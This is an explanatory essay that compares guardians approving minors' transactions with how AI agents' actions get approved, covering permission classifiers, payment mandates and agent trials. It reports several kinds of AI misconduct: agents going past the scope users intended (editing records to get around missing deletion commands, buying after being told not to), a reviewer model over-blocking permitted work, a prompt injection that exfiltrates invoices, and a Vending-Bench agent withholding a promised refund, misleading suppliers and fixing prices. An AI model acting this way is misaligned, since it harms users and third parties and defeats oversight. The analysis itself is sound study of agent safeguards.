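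For another group in the same study, a model let eight of the eighteen actions run and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Asking fewer questions therefore didn't produce better answers, though a session of about eleven minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

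The information in the request seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. The burglar's web page that collected the location of the spare key would have looked just as harmless.

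Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge twelve such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
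| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the volunteer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. This seems to have worked a little better than the log, but with only twenty people using each design, the difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also made them take twice as long to decide as with the short description and refuse more legitimate requests.

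### How often is the classifier wrong?

The 89% in Anthropic's experiment is one of the classifier's better results. The classifier blocks ordinary work by mistake only 0.4% of the time. But Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it missed nine of 52 overeager actions (17%), in which the agent had tried to help but gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic took these from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

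In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

An independent test found a far worse miss rate of 81%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel old jobs or delete old files, and defined exactly which items the agent could touch for each one. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected items it should have left alone. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 actions through.

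The gap between 17% and 81% has at least three causes. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote vague requests and put forbidden items next to permitted ones, whereas Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work and included only cases that somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures don't contradict each other.

The tests also included edits in the working folder, most of which skipped the classifier and still do. That folder held the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the record instead. These edits were 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 that were permitted.

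The third cause became clear in November, when *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The study looked only at actions that reached each product's automatic reviewer. It then resubmitted the recorded actions after adding a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

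| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files without saying to delete only their own. No reviewer could reliably enforce a limit that nobody had mentioned, so the high miss rates mostly measure how well reviewers guess unstated rules. The misses are easier to understand for that reason, but they are just as harmful, because a colleague would still lose the files.

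Stating the limits also reduced the share of permitted actions that the reviewers blocked, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Since the first stress test, Anthropic has given Claude Code's classifier more information about the project, and the classifier now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attack auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

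In the closest comparison on the ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 70% in April and 54% in November. But when Yang and colleagues had it judge the same 24 actions two more times, it missed ten and then sixteen, so it may have improved only slightly on these tasks.

### When is a check worth its cost?

The earlier calculation comparing approval with an undo assumed that the user spots every mistake. Without that assumption, a check pays for itself when

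*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, and *c* is the cost of asking. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

Suppose the household assistant wants to make a bank transfer that has a one in a thousand chance of being fraudulent, and fraud would cost the user €5,000. Reading the request takes the user half a minute, worth €0.50. If the user is as alert as the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, *d* is 0.136 and the check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × €5,000 × 0.136, or €0.68, which is more than the check costs. If the request comes after fifty others and *d* has dropped to 0.05, the check prevents an average loss of only €0.25, half of what it costs.

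With these values, a check needs to catch at least one in ten harmful actions to break even. A classifier that caught 89% would prevent an average of €4.45 of harm per action, and running it would probably cost far less than half a minute of someone's time.

The formula can mislead a designer who applies it to each question separately, because every question affects how carefully the user reads the next one. Fifty requests about filing email would prevent almost no loss, and they could reduce the value of a later question about the transfer to €0.25, down from €0.85 at the 17% rate found early in a session. A designer should count the €0.60 difference as part of the cost of the email questions.

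A clearer request can be worth the extra time it takes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests when given a short description and about 76% when the request showed the consequence. For the same transfer, that would raise the loss prevented from €2.25 to €3.79, while doubling the time would add only about €0.50 to the cost. Catch rates would be lower in everyday use, because half the requests in the study were unsafe and the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Even so, an improvement a third as large would justify the extra time.

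The formula also ignores good actions that a check wrongly blocks. When only one action in a thousand is harmful, nearly every action checked is good, so even a small rate of wrong blocks can matter. If each wrong block costs the user €2 in delay, the classifier's 0.4% error rate on ordinary work adds less than a cent per action. At the 32% rate in the first stress test, wrong blocks would add €0.64 per action, more than the cost of asking a person.

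### Replacing the guardian with a model

A model can review actions as fast as the agent takes them, and boredom doesn't affect its reviews. This partly answers Blycha and colleagues' objection that no responsible person can supervise an agent working at machine speed. If the assistant drafts forty emails in a minute, a model can check all forty, while the user would probably skim the first few and approve the rest.

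A parent deciding whether a child should sell a bicycle knows how the child gets to school, but the model knows much less about what the user wants. Auto mode's classifier has to infer such things from the limited material it receives. For example, a user whose estranged brother offers to cancel a loan is unlikely to mention the estrangement in a request about the boiler.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this. When Yang and colleagues sent the reviewers' recorded requests to stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the review, which Claude Code treats as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

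A reviewing model can also let the agent exceed limits that the user has stated. In one test with such limits in the request, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. It nearly always cited small, limited or reversible effects. That might be sensible when the user's wishes are unclear, but someone who has said "only delete my files" has already ruled out deleting anyone else's.

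Accountability is also lost when a classifier approves actions instead of a person. A guardian who approves a foolish sale can be asked to explain it, and in Egypt a minor's supervisor may have to pay for the harm. A classifier has no money and owes nobody a duty, so the user, who never saw the action, will often bear the loss unless a court makes the developer pay. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", which leaves much of the responsibility with the user.

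But requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee much accountability either. The log would show that a programmer approved the command that deleted the database. But if it was the sixtieth request of the afternoon, Anthropic's figures suggest that about 95% of people would have approved it too. Blaming the programmer would identify someone to pay for the damage, but it wouldn't make another deletion less likely.

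The person and the model could instead each do the part they are better at. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a reviewing model that can let an action run, refuse it or ask the user. A baseline version is instructed to ask when an action may be reasonable but lacks a detail that matters for safety, when it is unclear who authorised the action, or when the effect is serious and irreversible. It is instructed to refuse actions such as stealing passwords or tampering with audit records. The legal rule has the same three outcomes, but the model asks partly because it lacks information that the user has, and not only because the user could lose something.

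This makes better use of the user's attention than asking about every mixed act. The model can check that the heating engineer's deposit is still the $60 the user agreed to, and interrupt the user only if the engineer now wants $90. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend asking for clarification when a request's limits are uncertain, though they didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask. By contrast, Anthropic says auto mode currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

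## Can standing permissions and trial periods replace repeated approval?

When a child sells vegetables at a market stall, every sale is a mixed act, and a guardian could not practically approve each one. The Majalla and the German code both let the guardian give a standing permission, which approves a class of actions in advance. The Majalla also lets the guardian test the child first with a little money. AI agents now have similar mechanisms, partly because people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests.

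### Permission to trade

Under article 969 of the Majalla, a guardian who tells a discerning minor to go into business, or to buy and sell goods of a certain kind, has given permission to trade. The child then counts as an adult in those dealings, so sales and hirings are valid without further approval. But a child sent to market for particular things is acting as the guardian's agent on a single errand and gains no general power to trade.

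Silence can also count as permission. Under article 971, a guardian who knows that the child is trading and doesn't object has agreed to it. Software probably shouldn't copy this by treating a run of approvals as permission for similar actions later. A guardian who has watched a child trade for a month knows how the child trades, but a user who has approved fifty commands may not have read them. An "always allow" button is safer because the user has to press it, though some will press it just to stop the prompts.

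The Majalla makes permission harder to withdraw than to give. If people in the market know that a child has permission, article 973 requires the guardian to make the withdrawal known to most of them. Telling two or three people at home isn't enough. Permission ends when the guardian who gave it dies, but a court's permission survives the death or dismissal of the judge. Companies could sensibly adopt the same distinction, so that an agent's permission to spend lapses when the employee who granted it leaves, unless it came from company policy.

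### Pocket money, jobs and trifles

German parents can give a child pocket money instead of approving each purchase. Under section 110 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's version, a minor's contract is valid from the outset if the minor fulfils it with money the parents provided for that purpose or for free use. The child has to pay in full, so a twelve-year-old with €30 can buy a €30 game, but a bicycle bought in instalments isn't covered until the last one is paid.

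The household assistant's equivalent is a prepaid balance. If the user loads €50 a month, bad purchases can't cost more than that each month. But the assistant can still agree to pay more later. If it starts a free trial that becomes a €200 annual subscription, the payment will fail if the card is empty, but the user will still owe the money. To get the full protection of section 110, the software would also have to block any purchase the assistant can't pay for in full immediately.

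Sections 112 and 113 give a minor full legal capacity within one area of life. Parents can authorise a minor to run a business if the family court agrees, and the minor can then make any contracts the business entails. Withdrawing the authorisation also requires the court's agreement, presumably because suppliers and customers have come to rely on it. For a job, parents can usually give, restrict or withdraw permission themselves. If the scope of their permission is unclear, permission for one job counts as permission for others of the same kind. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, an approval normally covers a single action.

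A scoped credential, meaning a password or key that works only for certain services, limits an agent in a similar way. It is stronger than the legal device because it blocks actions outside its scope. An assistant can't make a payment with a key that opens only the calendar, whereas a minor with permission to run a bakery can still sign a contract to buy a boat, and someone then has to argue about whether the contract is valid.

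The Hanbali school exempts trifling purchases even by children too young to have discernment. *Hajr, Legal Disability*, which compares the Islamic schools, gives the examples of a child buying the usual things from a confectioner or buying a bird to set it free. Aliftaa.jo's *Islamic Ruling on the Buying and Selling Transactions* (2026), a Jordanian fatwa from August, applies the exemption to a three-year-old buying food at nursery. It permits such purchases if they are customary and the guardian agrees, but says it is better for the family to arrange the food with the school. Similarly, under the German code, cheap everyday purchases by adults who lack capacity are valid once both sides have fulfilled their obligations, unless the purchase seriously endangers the person or their assets.

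A small-value exemption would spare the household assistant's user many questions, but the user has to cap total spending as well as each purchase. A three-year-old makes few purchases in an afternoon, whereas an agent that may spend €2 without asking could do so a thousand times and lose €2,000.

### When one person's approval isn't enough

Roman-Dutch law, which applied in colonial Ceylon, recognised a further class of acts, which the Dutch jurist Johannes Voet described as those for which a guardian's authority is "necessary but not sufficient". He wrote that this authority is unnecessary for some other acts, and both necessary and sufficient for many. The judges in *Babaihamy v. Mabclnahamy et al* (1908) cited Voet when they held that children could accept a gift of land that their adoptive father had made in 1860.

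Voet's last class is an alternative to making an act void. The German code applies it to serious transactions, which parents can't complete without the family court's approval. A minor with permission to run a business can't complete them alone either. An AI agent's actions could similarly require a second approver. A company might let one manager approve an agent's payment of $500 but require two for $50,000. It might also require a second person's approval before an agent deletes a live database, rather than block the action entirely, because deletion is sometimes the right thing to do.

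A second approver helps only if the two people judge independently. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, the second review takes time but catches no additional mistakes.

### How a signed payment permission works

Standing permissions for agents are most developed in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers both purchases the user approves at checkout and purchases an agent completes while the user is away.

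Suppose the user wants a thermostat for no more than $200 and doesn't want to watch the price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the request. The user then confirms the purchase and its conditions, for example with a fingerprint, on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This screen is run by ordinary code because a language model could show the user one thing and sign another.

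The result is a pair of digitally signed documents called open mandates. One covers what the agent may buy and where, and the other covers payment. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent that copied them couldn't use them. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a user can set on the payment, including these:

| Limit | Example in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $200 |
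| Recipient | One named shop |
| Date | Between 31 March and 30 April 2026 |
| Frequency | Monthly, at most twelve times |
| Total budget | $1,000 across all payments |

When the agent finds a suitable thermostat, the shop sends it a signed copy of the order. The agent then signs two closed mandates, which tie the user's general permission to this order and this price. The shop checks the order against the first open mandate. The company that supplies the payment details, and the card network if there is one, check the payment against the second. Ordinary code must run these checks even if a company uses a language model elsewhere in the sale.

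If a company's software doesn't recognise one of the user's limits, it must treat that limit as violated. Otherwise, an older shop system could ignore a limit the user had set. A shop can also require the user to come back and confirm if it isn't sure it can supply what they want.

In AP2's worked example, the permission allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent uses it after thirteen seconds to pay $199. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but a user waiting for a price to fall could need a permission that lasts weeks, and may change their mind in that time.

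AP2 handles the household assistant's payments better than a general "always allow" rule would, but it doesn't check whether the thermostat is worth the money. Paying $199 satisfies the mandate even if the same model costs $100 elsewhere. The mandate limits the user's loss, but the user still depends on the agent to recognise a bad price.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved the budget but not every choice the agent makes. The open standard it describes records the terms that an agent accepts before a purchase, and stops higher-risk choices until a person approves them. For example, it could be worth asking the person before booking a cheap, nonrefundable hotel room, even if it is well within the budget.

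### Why can't a guardian limit permission to trade?

The Majalla's rule is the opposite of AP2's narrow limits. Under article 970, a guardian can't restrict permission to trade by time, place or type of goods. If a father permits his daughter to trade for one day, she may trade until he withdraws the permission. If he names only one market or one sort of goods, she may still trade in any market and in all goods.

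Part of the explanation is that permission in the Majalla removes a restriction on the child rather than delegating the guardian's power, so she trades with her own legal capacity. The more practical reason, which the article doesn't state, is probably to protect the people who deal with her. A miller who knows that the girl has permission sells her flour on credit. If her father could then reveal that he had allowed her to trade only in vegetables, or only on Tuesdays, the miller would lose the sale because of a limit he had no way of discovering. The requirement to announce in the market that permission has been withdrawn protects him in the same way.

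The Imami jurists described in *Hajr, Legal Disability* put this risk on the outsider. If a creditor tells a debtor to hand the money to the creditor's young son, and the son loses it, the debtor has to pay again. The jurists compare the instruction to a request to throw the money into the sea. A cautious debtor would therefore refuse to deal with the child, which keeps the child's money safe but leaves the child unable to do business.

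Agents can avoid this choice because a shop can check a signed limit in a fraction of a second, whereas the miller couldn't ask the girl's father about every sack. European law is moving toward such checks. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes digital attestations that could show a merchant that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person. Card payments don't routinely carry this information, but the standards body EMVCo is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

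The old reason for repeated approval still applies when a service can't see the limits a user has given an agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that access token still works. The shop accepts the token because it can't see the instruction not to buy, which exists only in the agent provider's records.

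Somebody then has to bear the loss. Rida explains that under most European civil laws, an agent binds the user only when it acts within the authority it was given. The exception is apparent authority, where the outsider had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. The shop in the shirt case could fairly argue that a working token gave it such a reason. A designer who wants narrow limits to hold should therefore make them visible to whoever relies on them.

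Making every limit visible could raise the prices users pay, because a shop that knows the user will pay up to $200 has little reason to charge $150. AP2 partly avoids this by sending the payment limits to the payment companies and not to the shop, but it also allows a shop to process its own payments, in which case the shop might see the limits.

Withdrawing a permission raises the same problem as granting it. Telling the assistant to stop buying is not effective notice unless the shops and payment companies also hear about it. *AAP* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would communicate a withdrawal across organisations within a set time. It also makes each permission short-lived, and a user hardly needs to announce the end of a permission that lasts only an hour.

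Even an hour can be too long for an action already waiting in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests numbering each version of an agent's authority. If an agent queues a trade under version 41 and version 42 then lowers its limit, the software that executes trades rejects the queued trade and makes the agent apply again. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading.

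In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for agents whose authority is limited and revocable. It would require these agents to keep records of what they do for their users, and would direct the national standards institute to find or develop ways to verify a user's permission. But Fortune notes that it wouldn't expressly require what the shirt buyer needs, a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment company's records.

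Despite these differences, the Majalla does have a narrow permission, the errand. A guardian who sends a child to buy particular goods authorises only that purchase. An AP2 mandate is much closer to an errand than to permission to trade, because the agent is spending someone else's money and has no legal capacity of its own to release. The conflict between the Majalla and agent security is therefore smaller than it appears from article 970.

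### Testing a child before handing over property

A discerning child can tell gross overpricing from slight, but this ability only qualifies the child to make bargains with a guardian's approval. Before handing over the young person's property for good, the guardian must establish that they can manage it without wasting it.

Under article 968, the guardian tests the child by giving him part of the property to trade with, and may hand over the rest if he proves to be of mature mind. *Hajr, Legal Disability* mentions letting a child manage property or buy and sell for some of his own needs. Even after the child reaches puberty, the guardian should not rush to hand over the property (article 981) and must keep withholding it from anyone who isn't yet mature (article 982).

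If a guardian hands over property before anyone has proved the child's maturity, and the child loses or destroys it, article 983 makes the guardian pay. The Majalla doesn't explain how this fits with a failed trial under article 968. Presumably the guardian doesn't have to repay the loss if the sum was reasonable for a trial, since guardians would hardly run trials if they had to repay every loss.

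The rule makes more sense for someone who gives an agent access to other people's property than for someone who risks only his own. An adult who gives an untested assistant full access to his own bank account would owe compensation only to himself. An administrator who gives an untested agent access to all the company's files is in much the same position as the hasty guardian. Holding the administrator responsible for the loss would be harsh if testing was impossible, but it seems fair if nobody tried.

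### Would agents that have run shops pass?

Several companies have given agents something close to the trial in article 968. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The business's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

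One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods. A child who sold her stock for even half its value would fail the Majalla's test of discernment.

The same model could surely have explained in conversation that $100 is more than $15, but it had trouble using that knowledge while customers were pressing it for favours. This supports the Hanafi case for testing a child through real trades. An agent that only haggled, while a person closed the deals, would have shown some of the same weakness, but nobody would have learned how it managed stock and money.

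Anthropic's second phase, later in 2025, used newer models and rarely had a losing week, partly because the agent now had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent, also running on Claude, to act as chief executive and approve any generous treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive granted requests for generous treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom, where reporters used forged board papers to suspend the second agent's powers and got much of the stock for free. Voet's double approval works poorly when both approvers share a weakness.

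By early 2026, AI agents could readily make a profit in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending machine business for a year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, which would easily pass the trial in article 968. But it also promised a customer a refund and decided not to send it, misled suppliers, and, in a multi-agent version, agreed prices with competitors. The Majalla's trial tests whether a child can look after her own property, not whether she is honest with strangers, so an agent can pass it by cheating them.

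Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found another weakness when it had customers' agents deal with businesses' agents in a simulated market. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply ten to thirty times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The household assistant might therefore hire the first heating engineer to reply, whatever the price.

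In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, buying and selling real belongings for 69 employees who each had $100 to spend. In parallel versions of the market, people with a stronger model got better prices, but those with a weaker one didn't seem to notice the difference. A trial that relies on the owner's opinion could therefore miss an agent's poor performance. A guardian who knows what flour costs can tell whether the child paid too much, but a satisfied user may not know what prices a better agent would have got.

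The models in these experiments are old as of December 2026, so their losses are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the design problems remain. A useful trial has to include customers who lie and sellers who rush the agent, and somebody has to compare the prices with what was available elsewhere.

### How long should a trial last?

A household can't learn much about rare mistakes from a short trial. Even if one purchase in twenty were bad on average, the assistant would still make 50 purchases without a bad one about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). To be about 95% sure that the rate is below one in a thousand, the household would need to see roughly 3,000 purchases without a bad one, and this assumes that later purchases resemble earlier ones.

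A developer or an outside tester can run 3,000 trials in a simulation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Their scheme has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent could still have to ask the user. A certificate could replace some of the testing a guardian would do, but it couldn't show whether the agent understands this household, where it needs to ask about an estranged brother's offer but may not need to ask about a heating engineer's deposit.

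Children also keep what they have learned, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. Under Shajari's scheme, an agent therefore doesn't automatically keep its authority after a relevant change. Its authority can shrink until there is new evidence, then grow again up to a ceiling that its owner has set. For example, the household assistant's $200 limit could drop to $50 after an update and return to $200 after a month of good purchases.

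A lower limit makes the test cheaper and safer. Someone who loads $50 for the first month can lose at most $50 if the assistant shops badly. But good behaviour with $50 is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle $5,000, because swindlers try harder for larger sums. The user should raise the limit in steps and keep some purchases, such as a new boiler, outside it altogether.

### How users widen an agent's freedom

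Many programmers already run an informal trial of this kind. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. New users give the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by about their 750th session. Over the same period, they go from interrupting it in about 5% of turns to 9%. These users resemble a guardian who gives permission to trade and then keeps watch.

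The figures don't prove that users had tested the agent and found it reliable. Anthropic's account, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes trust building steadily but adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and only later found the setting. Others may have had bad experiences and left before their 750th session, so the experienced group could be mostly people who were satisfied or lucky.

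Other users hardly run a trial at all. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, in which nearly everything runs without asking for approval, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of them were surely working in sealed environments where little could go wrong, but the others who started in bypass mode gave the agent nearly full permission without a trial.

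Clicking "don't ask again" saves a rule that may be narrow or broad. A rule that lets the agent run one project's tests is narrow, but one that lets it run any Python program is almost unlimited, much as under article 970 permission to sell vegetables becomes permission to sell anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode, perhaps months after the click.
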